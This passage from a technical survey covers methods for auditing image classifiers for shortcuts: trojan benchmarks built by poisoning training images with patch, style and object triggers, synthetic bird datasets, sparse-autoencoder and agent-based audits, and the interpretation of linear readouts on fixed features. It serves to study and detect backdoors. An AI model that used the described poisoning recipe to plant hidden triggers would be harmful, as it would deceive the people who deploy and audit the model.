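| Type of trojan | Trigger | Example | Images that get the chosen label |
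|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image | A smiley face makes the output "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style | The whole image repainted in another style | Elephant skin makes the output "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| Natural feature | An object already in the photograph | A fork makes the output "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

To implant the patches and styles, they altered and relabelled about one training image in 3,000. For each natural feature, they changed only the labels of photographs that already contained the object, about one in 1,500. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 points. A test set without smiley faces would not have revealed the first trojan, and many real failures also go undetected when the test set lacks the feature that triggers them.

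They first gave 16 attribution methods an unfair advantage by supplying images that contained the patches. They then measured how well each method's map correlated with the patch's true location. Most methods barely beat an edge detector, if at all, even though an edge detector doesn't use the network. Only occlusion consistently did better, on both the ResNet-50 and a second network. Occlusion covers one region at a time and records the change in the output, so it is a simple test with altered images.

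They then tried nine tools that synthesise or search for images that trigger a given label, without any examples of the trojan. For each trojan, 100 people saw a tool's ten best images and chose the trigger from eight options. With any single tool, people chose correctly at most half the time on average, while guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. The most successful tools included one that trains an image generator to make patches that fool the network, and one that searches for natural pictures with a similar effect. Showing the images from all nine tools together gave the best average, though the improvement was not statistically significant. None of the tools worked on the style trojans.

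The task was easier than a real audit because the tools already had the label to investigate and the correct trigger was always among the eight options. There was also no option for a model without a trojan, so the results don't measure false alarms.

A later competition, described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), removed the list of options for four secret trojans. Entrants knew each trojan's target label and that its trigger was a natural object, but had to guess the object. Across five entries, 15 of the 20 guesses were right, and two entries identified all four objects.

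Both of those entries compared the altered network with a normal one. One of them, TextCAVs, turns words into directions in the network's activations and measures how sensitive a label is to each direction. It then identifies words whose directions affect the label in the altered network but not in an ordinary ImageNet network. For the label "drum", this comparison led to "carrot". An auditor with only the suspect model could not make this comparison. It is more practical if the model started from public pretrained weights, because the auditor can use the original model as the reference.

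### Synthetic birds with known parts

A planted tag lets an auditor check whether a method finds one feature, but not whether it ranks several features correctly. To test such rankings, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) made *FunnyBirds*, a dataset of computer-generated birds. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images.

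A program draws the birds, so it can redraw the same scene without the tail. The resulting drop in the model's score for the correct species is an estimate of the tail's importance. Hesse and colleagues also put birds with missing parts in the training set, so the drop is less likely to come from the image being unfamiliar.

To score an attribution map, they add up its values within each part and compare the ranking with the one from the removals:

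score = 1/2 + ρ/2,

where ρ is the rank correlation, averaged over the test images. Suppose removing the tail, wings, beak, eyes and feet lowers the model's score by 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. A map that swaps the tail and the wings but ranks the rest correctly has a ρ of 0.9, so it scores 0.95. Random rankings would average 0.5.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of models and explanation methods, and all were weak on this score. The methods tended to find the important parts but did not reliably show which mattered more. The ranking of the methods also changed from one network to another, so a method that does well on a ResNet-50 may not be the best choice for a vision transformer.

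Removing parts is an imperfect way to measure which ones the model uses. Most species can be identified without all five parts, so removing the tail may barely change the score if the model can recognise the bird from its wings and beak. The researchers acknowledge that their ranking treats each part as if it acted alone. They also acknowledge that the images are not fully realistic, but report that adding real backgrounds and textured parts made little difference to their results.

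### Sparse autoencoders and automated auditors

Newer tests apply the same idea to sparse autoencoders and to AI systems that run the audit themselves. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a classifier meant to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Every pneumothorax case in its training data has a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, so the classifier can get the right answer by detecting the tube.

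An SAE divides the X-ray representations into directions. For each direction, an AI agent sees the five training images that activate that direction most, with the active patches highlighted. The agent then scores the direction from 0 (clear evidence of pneumothorax) to 10 (a clearly spurious feature, such as a device or an image border).

This test is closer to medical practice than one that uses a smiley face, because chest drains do accompany pneumothorax. But the agent's instructions mention the drains, so the test resembles the condition in which Adebayo and colleagues warned their participants. The agent also judges only what a direction seems to track, not whether the classifier uses it. A stricter test would leave the drains out of the instructions and include an SAE from a classifier trained on cases without drains.

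*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent that runs experiments on the model. The agent proposes a property that the model may rely on, tests the idea, and revises its conclusion and tries again if the conclusion doesn't match the model's behaviour. The researchers built a benchmark to measure how well such methods detect reliance, and report that the agent also found previously unreported dependencies in pretrained models. Checking conclusions against behaviour is an advantage over naming a direction from its top images. But the agent can't find a property it doesn't propose, so the benchmark's results depend on how unusual its planted properties are.

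Other SAE tests measure whether the directions match known concepts, which is only part of what an audit needs. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), SAEs trained on DINOv3's representations of ImageNet photographs found directions that matched labelled objects in a separate collection of scenes. On almost every measure, they did better than simpler ways of dividing the representation. These objects are common, but a shortcut may be rare, and SAEs on artificial data mostly recovered the common features. Planting the same tag in 50%, 5% and 0.5% of the training images would test how rare a feature can be before the SAE stops finding it.

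### Are planted features too easy to find?

A planted tag is usually small, distinctive and almost perfectly correlated with one label, whereas natural shortcuts are often more diffuse and less reliably tied to the label. Casper and colleagues raise this objection to their own benchmark. They point out that implanting a trojan tends to create a strong association, so a trojan may be much easier to find than a real fault.

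One reply is that an easy test can still rule out bad methods. The competition report by Casper and colleagues calls trojans a "basic sanity check", and a tool that can't find a smiley face deserves little trust with subtler features. This argument holds only if planted features are easier to find than natural ones, which is doubtful for some of them. A blurred background is harder to see than many natural shortcuts, and a style trojan may be hard to recognise from any picture. The 2023 study is therefore cautious about treating failure on its 12 trojans as strong evidence against a tool.

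Researchers can also plant weaker features. The secret trojan that linked chairs to the label "coho salmon" worked on only 17.6% of images, but four of the five competition entries identified it. So people can find a trojan even when it usually fails, at least if they have the target label and a clean network.

A third option is to use shortcuts that nobody planted. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) collects them from a network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. For each class, the researchers selected five neurons and, from the images the network assigned to that class, the five that activated each neuron most. Crowdworkers then judged whether the property highlighted in those images was part of the object or only accompanied it, which made it spurious. Of the first 232 classes, 93 had at least one spurious feature.

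*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended this to all 1,000 classes. The workers labelled 4,370 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs as core and 630 as spurious. At least one feature was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15 classes. When the researchers checked whether each label held for a larger set of images, 96.5% of the core labels and 86.8% of the spurious labels did, so the spurious labels are less reliable.

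Auditing tools can use these labels as a partial answer key. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) follow the Salient ImageNet procedure to test a program that names neurons. The program searches much as UNBOX does, but scores each idea by the neuron's activation rather than a class probability. They report that the resulting pictures reveal biases similar to those found by methods that need the network's gradients.

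Natural shortcuts make the test more realistic but the correct answers less certain. The workers judged only five features per class in one network, so a reported shortcut that isn't on the list may be real and shouldn't automatically count as a false alarm. A different network may also ignore a listed feature, in which case an auditor would be right not to report it. Before scoring an audit against these labels, someone needs to edit the listed features in test images and check that the audited model's output changes.

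## Fixed features with a learned readout

Deep networks are hard to audit partly because training can change every layer. An alternative is to choose the features in advance. The designer fixes a map φ that turns an image *x* into a list of numbers, then trains only a linear readout on those numbers. The score for label *c* is

*S_c*(*x*) = *k_c* + Σ*_j* *W_cj* φ*_j*(*x*),

where φ*_j*(*x*) is the value of feature *j*, *W_cj* is that feature's weight for label *c*, and *k_c* is a constant. Everything the model learns from the labels is in the matrix *W* and these constants.

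Because φ is fixed, an auditor knows without measuring anything that training the readout didn't add a feature to the representation or strengthen one already there. A probe on φ gives the same result before and after that training. If φ is itself a trained network with frozen weights, its features may still come from the earlier training. Edits to the features are also easy to interpret, because there are no later layers to compensate for them.

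### What the weights make exact

The contribution of feature *j* to the score is *W_cj*φ*_j*(*x*), and the contributions add up to the score minus the constant. *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks* (Landecker, Thomure and colleagues, 2013) shows why the contributions are more informative than the gradient. Suppose the score is 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂. The inputs (3, −1) and (−1, 3) both score 4, and the gradient is (2, 2) for both. The contributions are 6 and −2 for the first input and −2 and 6 for the second, so they show which feature made the score positive.

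Two adjustments make contributions easier to read. The model predicts the label with the highest score, so the auditor should look at differences between labels. If a feature has a weight of 5 for "waterbird" and 4 for "landbird", raising it by 1 favours "waterbird" by only one point. A feature that hardly varies between images can also have a large contribution without helping to tell them apart. Subtracting the feature's average *m_j* removes that constant part. The contribution to the choice of label *a* over label *b*, compared with an average image, is then

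(*W_aj* − *W_bj*)(φ*_j*(*x*) − *m_j*).

A linear readout can also have a single best solution. With two labels coded as *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and no constant term, ridge regression chooses the weights *w* that minimise

Σ*_i* (*y_i* − *w*·φ(*x_i*))² + λ‖*w*‖².

When λ is above zero, this function is strictly convex, which means that it curves upwards in every direction and has one lowest point:

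*w* = (ΦᵀΦ + λ*I*)⁻¹Φᵀ*y*,

where Φ has one row of features for each training image. Two people who use the same features, images and λ will get the same weights, whatever starting point they use. Logistic regression with the same penalty also has one optimum, although a program has to find it step by step. Deep networks have no such guarantee.

Rearranging the solution gives *w* = Σ*_i* *a_i*φ(*x_i*), with *a_i* = (*y_i* − *w*·φ(*x_i*))/λ. The score of a new image *x* is therefore a sum over the training images, in which image *i* contributes *a_i*φ(*x_i*)·φ(*x*). Deleting a training image would also change the other terms, so its contribution isn't the effect of deleting it. But refitting a readout takes much less computation than retraining a deep network, so an auditor can measure that effect by deleting the image and refitting.

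### A large weight on a channel with no signal

Exact weights are still easy to misread. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn researchers who use classifiers to find out which parts of the brain respond to a task. In their simplest example, channel 1 records the signal of interest, *s*, plus interference from something like a heartbeat, *d*. Channel 2 records only the interference:

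*x*₁ = *s* + *d*,

*x*₂ = *d*.

The weights 1 and −1 recover the signal perfectly, because *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *s*. Channel 2 contains no signal, but its weight is as large in magnitude as channel 1's.

Something similar could happen in a bird classifier. Suppose channel 1 measures the brightness of the plumage, which depends on the species and the lighting, and channel 2 measures the brightness of the background, which depends only on the lighting. If *s* = 1 and *d* = 2, the channels read 3 and 2, and their contributions are 3 and −2. The model uses the background's brightness to correct for the lighting, but an auditor might mistake it for a shortcut. Unlike the water in Waterbirds, this background has no correlation with the label, and removing it would make the classifier less accurate.

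A channel without signal can even get the largest weight. In a second example by Haufe and colleagues, the two classes average 1.5 and −1.5 in channel 1, and both average 0 in channel 2. The noise has variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. With normally distributed noise, a classifier using only channel 1 would get about 93% of cases right, one using only channel 2 would do no better than guessing, and the best combination of the two channels would get about 99% right.

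The sizes of the weights also depend on how strongly each channel records the interference. If channel 2 recorded 2*d* instead of *d*, the best weights would be 1 and −0.5, even though the signal is the same. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) concludes that interference largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights, and that the weights alone can't show which part of the input produced the output.

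Haufe and colleagues recommend converting the weights into a pattern, which shows how strongly each channel varies with the output:

*a_j* = Cov(*x_j*, *S*(*x*)).

In the first example, suppose *s* has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with *d*. The output is *s*, so the pattern is Cov(*s* + *d*, *s*) = 1 for channel 1 and Cov(*d*, *s*) = 0 for channel 2. In the second example, the pattern is also zero for channel 2.

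Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how several explanation methods score two channels like these. (A suppressor variable is a channel that has no association with the label but improves the prediction.) Setting the suppressor's weight to zero increases the error, and so does shuffling its values among the examples, so it is important by both tests but not by the pattern. Wilming and colleagues regard the nonzero scores as a fault because they define a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the label. Those scores are correct for an auditor who wants to know what the output depends on, but an auditor can learn more by also using the pattern, which shows how each channel is associated with the label.

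| Weight | Pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The output uses the feature, which also varies with the output; it may be core or spurious |
| Large | Near zero | The output uses the feature, probably to cancel interference |
| Near zero | Large | The feature varies with the output, but the readout ignores it |

Choosing a sparse model, one with few nonzero weights, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out that such a model may still need a suppressor to predict as well as possible. How often suppressors get large weights depends on the data. In partly simulated recordings from the surface of the brain, researchers found that in most cases channels without signal were unlikely to get high weights.

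### Two identical channels

Duplicate features cause a different problem. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both equal to *y*, which is +1 or −1. Any weights that add up to 1 predict the label perfectly, so the penalty decides how to divide them. Averaged over the examples, ridge regression minimises

(1 − *w*₁ − *w*₂)² + λ(*w*₁² + *w*₂²).

The solution is *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 1/(2 + λ), and the table uses λ = 0.1. The lasso replaces the squared weights with their absolute values, so one weight of 0.95 has the same penalty as two weights that add up to 0.95, and many solutions are equally good.

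| Method | Weight on channel 1 | Weight on channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| Lasso, one solution | 0.95 | 0 |
| Lasso, another solution | 0 | 0.95 |
| Lasso, a third solution | 0.475 | 0.475 |

A program that fits the lasso by adjusting one weight at a time, starting from zero, will put all the weight on whichever channel comes first. An auditor might then conclude that only the first channel contained the useful property. Ridge regression has a unique solution here, but it can also be misleading. With ten identical channels, each would get a weight of about 0.1 and might look unimportant, although together they determine the output.

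In both cases, the pattern is the same for every copy. Image features are rarely identical, but those at neighbouring scales and orientations are often strongly correlated, so it is safer to add up the contributions of related features than to rank individual weights. Deleting a group of features and refitting the readout instead tests whether the model could do as well without them.

### Stored prototypes in HMAX models

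These calculations assume that each channel has a known meaning, but a fixed feature can be as hard to interpret as a learned one. This can happen, for example, in HMAX models, a family of image classifiers inspired by the visual cortex. Thomure, Mitchell and Kenyon (2013) built the following version in *On the Role of Shape Prototypes in Hierarchical Models of Vision*.

1. The program makes nine copies of a greyscale image at different sizes. It applies Gabor filters, which are small striped patterns that respond to edges at a particular orientation. There are four orientations, and each filter covers 11×11 pixels.
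2. Pooling keeps the largest response in each 10×10 neighbourhood, so a small shift in an edge makes little difference.
3. The program compares each 7×7 block of pooled responses, *r*, with a set of stored prototypes. The match with prototype *p* is exp(−5‖*r* − *p*‖²), after scaling both lists to length 1. An exact match scores 1, while a cosine similarity of 0.9 scores only 0.37.
4. For each prototype, the program keeps the best match across all positions and sizes. This gives one number per prototype.
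5. A support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier, learns a weight for each of these numbers.

The usual way to choose prototypes is imprinting, which copies blocks of responses from random places in the training images. Researchers had argued that these prototypes form a dictionary of useful shapes because they come from real images. Thomure and colleagues tested this by replacing the imprinted prototypes with random ones, drawing each entry independently from between 0 and 1.

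The two tasks were telling cars from planes and telling one face from another. The images showed computer-drawn objects on random natural backgrounds, so the backgrounds could not help with classification. Each task had seven levels of difficulty, with more variation in position, size and viewpoint at each level. A classifier with 4,075 random prototypes did almost exactly as well as one with the same number of imprinted prototypes.

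Random and imprinted prototypes gave similar results even with as few as ten prototypes, so the similarity did not depend on having a large set. To test whether random prototypes work only in combination, Thomure and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each prototype, and again found no significant difference between the two kinds. They then looked at the ten image patches that best matched each of the most useful prototypes for faces. The patches for an imprinted prototype showed similar parts of faces, while those for a random prototype had no obvious shape in common.

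The experiment used only five training/test splits, so it could have missed small differences. It also doesn't show that a completely random network would do as well, because both versions used the same designed filters and pooling. But it is good evidence that a feature can help a linear classifier without matching any shape that people recognise. The readout may show exactly how much a random prototype contributed to the "car" score, but an auditor still won't know what property of the car the prototype detected.

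### Tracing contributions back to the image

Landecker and colleagues needed a new attribution method to find out what an HMAX-type network relied on, even though its prototypes were imprinted. They trained the network, which had 1,000 prototypes, to distinguish chairs from dalmatians using 30 photographs of each. It averaged 94% accuracy on test photographs. They needed the new method because the readout's weights gave each prototype's contribution but not the part of the photograph it had matched.

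Their method, contribution propagation, traces the readout's contributions back to the pixels, much as relevance propagation does. If *C*(*j*) is the contribution of unit *j*, then an input *i* to that layer gets

*C*(*i*) = Σ*_j* share(*i*, *j*) *C*(*j*),

where the shares for each unit add up to 1. There are separate rules for the two kinds of unit in HMAX. For a unit that keeps the largest of its inputs, that input gets the whole contribution, and ties divide it equally. For a unit that compares its inputs *r_i* with a prototype's values *p_i*,

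share(*i*, *j*) = exp(−β(*r_i* − *p_i*)²) / Σ*_k* exp(−β(*r_k* − *p_k*)²).

Suppose a prototype contributes 0.6 and has two inputs. One matches exactly and the other differs by a squared distance of 0.2. With β = 5, the exponentials are 1 and 0.37, so the inputs get about 0.44 and 0.16.

In the chair network, the second rule distinguishes much less between inputs. Each prototype has 392 inputs (7×7 positions and eight orientations), which the network scales together to length 1. All the values are positive, so the squared differences add up to at most 2, an average of about 0.005 per input. The average exponential is therefore at least 0.97, and most inputs get nearly equal shares. The result shows which patch of the image matched the prototype, but not much about which edges in the patch were important.

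That is enough to separate an object from its background. Many of the maps highlighted the chair or the dog, but Landecker and colleagues judged by eye that in 5 of the 60 test classifications, most of the contribution seemed to come from the background. In one, a patterned background resembled a dalmatian's coat. In another, it was unclear why the background counted towards "chair". So fixing the features did not stop the readout from learning to use backgrounds.

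The count of five is a rough estimate, both because it depends on judgement and because assigning the whole contribution to the largest input can exaggerate a region's importance. For example, if a prototype's best match is 0.80 in the background and its next best is 0.79 on the chair, the background is assigned the whole contribution, even though covering it would lower the feature by only 0.01. Replacing the backgrounds of the five photographs would better test whether the classifier depended on them.

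### What wavelet scattering gives up in accuracy

A scattering transform uses fixed features that have mathematical definitions. It starts with wavelets, which are small wave patterns that respond to detail of a particular size and orientation. If ψ₁ is a wavelet, ψ₂ is a larger one and *A* averages over a local region, the two main kinds of feature are

first order: *A*|*x* ⋆ ψ₁|,

second order: *A*||*x* ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂|,

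where ⋆ means applying a filter at every position. A first-order feature measures how much fine vertical striping there is in a region, for example. Averaging discards how that striping varies within the region, and the second-order features recover some of this information by filtering again before averaging. Small shifts and distortions of the image have little effect on either kind.

In *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (2019), Zarka, Thiry and colleagues measured how well such features work on ImageNet. They used four sizes and eight orientations, which gave 1,539 features at each position on a 14×14 grid. They trained a linear classifier on the features, and a nonlinear classifier with two hidden layers like the one at the end of AlexNet. The table gives the share of images for which the first guess was correct.

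| Features | Linear classifier | Nonlinear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering alone | 26.1% | 42.0% |
| Scattering with a learned dictionary | 51.6% | 59.2% |
| AlexNet's learned features | | 56.5% |

The dictionary stage works much like a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 directions, about 4% of which are active at a time, but Zarka and colleagues trained the dictionary together with the classifier to predict the labels. The features of the model with 51.6% accuracy are therefore not entirely fixed. This model is almost twice as accurate as the one with fixed features, but an auditor also has to work out what the learned directions represent.

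As with a failed linear probe, the poor result for scattering alone doesn't mean the information was missing. Zarka and colleagues note that images can be recovered from their scattering features, and the nonlinear classifier did much better with the same features. The dictionary seems to help by removing variation that has little to do with the label, since it discards about half of the features' energy.

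Loosening the mathematical constraints on the dictionary stage raised first-guess accuracy with the nonlinear classifier from 59.2% to 62.8%, but the stage no longer computed the sparse code that was supposed to explain the accuracy. These results are old, and ResNet-152 was already far ahead at the time. Its top five guesses included the correct label for 94.1% of images, compared with 44.7% for the linear classifier on scattering features.

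### Textures in 2026

Textures should suit scattering better than ImageNet photographs, because averages over a region capture much of what distinguishes one texture from another. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, first checked what the features preserve by generating new images with the same scattering values as a given texture and comparing them by eye. The generated images kept the recognisable appearance of the textures. This check is useful for any fixed map, because every readout must give the same score to two images with identical features.

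Zhang and colleagues then compared a fixed scattering transform with networks that learn more. All the models had a linear readout. Two of the networks started from the scattering transform, and training could adjust its filters and combine information across colour channels. One of these two was penalised for moving far from the original filters. They also trained the same architecture from random weights. A final network kept the wavelets fixed but learned how to recombine their outputs at each layer. The table gives the models' average test accuracy with the full training sets.

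| Model | DTD (textures) | EuroSAT (satellite images) | MINC-2500 (materials in photographs) | SuroTex (textures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scattering | 35.4% | 87.1% | 40.6% | 94.6% |
| Adjusted scattering, with strong penalty | 40.8% | 92.0% | 50.0% | 97.6% |
| Adjusted scattering, no penalty | 43.3% | 94.5% | 57.2% | 98.9% |
| Random starting weights | 34.1% | 92.0% | 55.4% | 98.8% |
| Fixed wavelets, learned recombination | 21.9% | 92.0% | 69.6% | 99.5% |

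Fixed features lose much more accuracy on some datasets than on others. On SuroTex, fixed scattering is within five points of the best model. On MINC-2500, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the least texture-like of the four datasets, it is 29 points behind. More training images of the same kind would probably not close that gap, because the linear readout was only about 41% accurate even on the images it was trained on.

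Fixed features leave less to learn, but with few training images they beat a network that started from random weights in only some of the tests. With 10% of DTD, fixed scattering reached 17.2% accuracy, compared with 11.1% for the network that started from random weights. With 0.5% of EuroSAT, it reached 27.8%, compared with 45.4%. The version that started from scattering and adjusted it without a penalty beat both in each case. Zhang and colleagues partly explain this by proving a limit on how much accuracy can fall between training and test images. Under certain stability conditions, the limit is tighter for networks that stay closer to their starting point.

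They argue that an adjusted network remains interpretable if its filters still look like wavelets. A wavelet's values average to zero, so they measured how far each trained filter's average was from zero, and how far the filter was from the most similar wavelet of the original type. The adjusted filters did much better on both measures than filters that had started from random weights. The penalty kept the adjusted filters closer to their original form, but the strong version lowered accuracy on MINC-2500 by seven points.

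This is reasonable evidence about the individual filters, but weaker evidence that an auditor could understand the whole network, because training can also change how the filters combine. A late channel might depend on many wavelet-like filters without corresponding to any property a person could name.

### Fixed filters with learned mixing

The network that did best on MINC-2500 belongs to a family that treats space and channels separately. Each layer first filters every channel with fixed wavelets, which measure how that channel varies across the image. It then computes each new channel as a weighted sum of the filtered channels at the same position, with weights learned during training.

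*Spatial filters in neural network models of visual cortex do not need to be learned* (Passi, Kazemian and Bonner, 2024), a conference abstract, reports that a network of this kind rivals a conventional trained network at predicting responses in the human visual cortex, with far fewer learned parameters. Predicting brain responses is a different goal from classifying images, and the abstract gives no scores.

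The models are easier to describe than an ordinary deep network, but they don't keep everything learned from the labels in one matrix. Each mixing stage is a set of linear readouts of the filtered channels, so the earlier calculations apply at every layer. A large mixing weight may cancel interference, and related channels may split the weight between them. Mixing can also overfit. On DTD, the network with learned recombination was almost perfect on its training images but scored only 21.9% on new ones.

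A designer can learn the mixing without labels. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to each layer of an 11-layer network in turn, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The method has a unique solution, so another researcher should get essentially the same features from the same photographs. If a designer then adds a ridge readout, everything the model learns from labels is again in one matrix.

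Passi and colleagues tested whether people could recognise these features. For each final channel, they took the images that gave the highest and lowest values. Participants saw a group of 24 images from one end of the range and chose which of two further groups, one from each end, matched it.

| Network | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% |
| Components learned in the last layer only | 60% |
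| Components learned in every layer | 87% |
| Conventional network trained with labels | 96% |
| Guessing | 50% |

Learning components in every layer clearly made the channels easier to recognise, but the untrained network already accounts for 18 of the 37 points above chance. The task was also fairly easy, since people chose between two groups at opposite extremes. Colin and colleagues found with another two-choice task that people can sometimes succeed by ruling out the wrong answer. They might match the groups by overall colour or clutter without being able to say what the channel tracks.

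Participants recognised channels faster if the channels varied more between images, with a correlation of 0.37 between a channel's rank and people's reaction times. But a channel that varies little can have a large weight in the readout, so the channels people recognise fastest may not be the ones that most affect the output.

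## Retraining or thinning the readout of a frozen network

Designers now usually take fixed features from an already trained network instead of choosing them by formula. They freeze the network and fit a new readout on its last representation. The earlier calculations for linear readouts still apply, but the features came from training, so an auditor has to find out what they track and which stage of training produced them.

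In an audit, refitting the readout on different images can show whether the model could have used a feature that it ignores. Refitting it so that most weights are zero leaves fewer features to examine.

### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues developed deep feature reweighting to repair classifiers that rely on a spurious feature. For Waterbirds, it works as follows.

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, without correcting for the link between bird and background.
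2. Take labelled images that the network has not trained on. Keep all the images in the smallest of the four groups, and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
3. Run these images through the network, save the last representation, and rescale each of its 2,048 entries to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
4. Discard the old readout and fit a logistic regression that predicts the bird type, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.
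5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten random draws and average the weights.

The balanced set has only about 500 images, a quarter of the number of entries, so the penalty is important. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 87.7% without the penalty and to 92.9% with it. Average accuracy, weighted to the training mix, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected when a model stops using a background that usually matches the label.

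Retraining more of the network on the same few images didn't help. Worst-group accuracy was 90.7% after retraining the last block of layers and 35.6% after retraining every layer from scratch.

Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the readout of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of paintings. They then tested it on images whose shape and texture suggest different classes. Retraining raised the share of answers that matched the shape rather than the texture only from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such photographs gives 81.4%. Most of the preference for texture therefore seems to come from the layers before the readout.

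Step 2 requires someone to label the backgrounds. The method can therefore test whether a suspected shortcut is hiding a core feature, but it can't find a shortcut that nobody suspects.

### Present in the representation, underweighted in the readout

Retraining the readout works on Waterbirds because the network already distinguishes the birds, as the tests on grey backgrounds showed. The table repeats the worst-group accuracy of the two models described earlier and adds that of two others, which Kirichenko and colleagues trained for comparison.

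| Training images | Usual test images | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and background unrelated | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The 95% model scores 20 points lower with backgrounds than without them. Some of that loss might occur without a shortcut, since a busy background makes a bird harder to recognise. The first model, a good control for this, loses only three points. The correlation in the training images therefore accounts for about 17 of the 20 points.

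The model in the last row never saw a background in training, so it can't have learned to associate water with waterbirds. It still scores only 75.2% on the usual images, presumably because backgrounds are unfamiliar to it. The control is necessary because low worst-group accuracy alone doesn't prove that a model has learned the shortcut.

Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, training networks to name the background, with the bird as the spurious feature. With a 95% match between bird and background, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on the usual images and 93.1% on backgrounds without birds. These networks were relying on the bird, so a general preference for backgrounds does not fully explain the original result.

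### Did Waterbirds training produce the bird features?

The ResNet-50 in these experiments was trained first on ImageNet and then on Waterbirds. To measure how much the second stage added, Izmailov and colleagues froze the ImageNet network and fitted only a readout on balanced Waterbirds images. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when the network itself had also been trained on Waterbirds. For ConvNeXt Large, a newer network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, the two figures were 94% and 94.3%. That version of ImageNet includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes.

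The network therefore had most of its ability to tell the birds apart before it was trained on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds shouldn't be the main test of whether a method learns good features.

Kirichenko and colleagues ran a similar comparison on two datasets. The second was CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the label is whether the person has blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. The table shows worst-group accuracy after they retrained the readout.

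| Training before the readout | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The dataset only, from random weights | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Training on the dataset itself contributes much more on CelebA than on Waterbirds, which has fewer than 4,800 training images. That seems to be too few to learn good bird features from scratch. A retrained readout therefore needs the same pretrained baseline as a probe does.

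Izmailov and colleagues also retrained readouts to examine a method that Sagawa and colleagues had used to improve Waterbirds models, which minimises the loss on the worst group. Before the readouts were retrained, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with the special method. Afterwards, it was 91.1% and 90%. The special method had apparently improved the readout rather than the features. An auditor who compared only the original accuracies might have concluded that it had improved the features.

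### Dominoes, and where decoding failed

Kirichenko and colleagues avoided the complication of pretraining by training a small ResNet-20 from random weights on Dominoes, the images with two halves. The bottom half (a digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle) defines the label, and they varied how often the top half (a 0 or a 1) matched that label. They then fitted a new readout on balanced images.

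When the halves matched in 95% or 99% of training images, the new readout recovered the core feature almost as well as a model trained on the bottom halves alone. When the two halves matched in every image, the new readout failed only on cars and trucks.

A high score here doesn't prove that training on the full images taught the network the core feature, because features learned for one kind of image often help with another. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks only on the 0s and 1s, then fitted readouts for the bottom halves. These readouts were 92.5% accurate on digits, 92.1% on clothes and 61.4% on vehicles.

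With a perfect match in training, the network that had seen both halves clearly beat this control only on digits, at 99% against 92%, and the results were comparable on clothes and vehicles. So that network had clothing features, but there is no good evidence that it learned them from the clothes it saw in training. With a 95% or 99% match, it beat the control on all three versions.

Another experiment grouped handwritten digits into five classes of two digits each and linked a colour to each class. When colour matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%, and retraining the readout raised it to 77.3%. Guessing would score 20%, so the network had preserved a lot of information about the digits' shapes. However, there is no comparable figure for an untrained network.

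### When training suppresses the core feature

Earlier studies were more pessimistic. Shah and colleagues (2020), for example, used Dominoes images to argue that networks can ignore a complex feature when a simple one is available. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that this work covered only perfect correlations and examined only the output, which can be unaffected by a feature that the representation still contains.

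Hermann and Lampinen's results are harder to reconcile with those of Kirichenko and colleagues, because Hermann and Lampinen used probes and still had difficulty decoding some predictive features. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude from their experiments that core features remain decodable if the spurious correlation is below 100% or the difference in complexity is not extreme. But in Hermann and Lampinen's binary experiments, the hard feature was difficult to decode with probes even when the easy one matched the label only 80% of the time, so an imperfect correlation is not enough.

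The hard feature in those experiments predicted the label only 90% of the time, while the core feature in Dominoes always predicts it. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) argue that this kind of noise can determine whether retraining works. In their model, the label is *y* = *x* + noise, where *x* is the core feature and the noise has variance *C*. In the training data, the spurious feature is *z* = *y* + noise, with noise of variance *S*. In the new data, *z* is only noise, with variance *S*.

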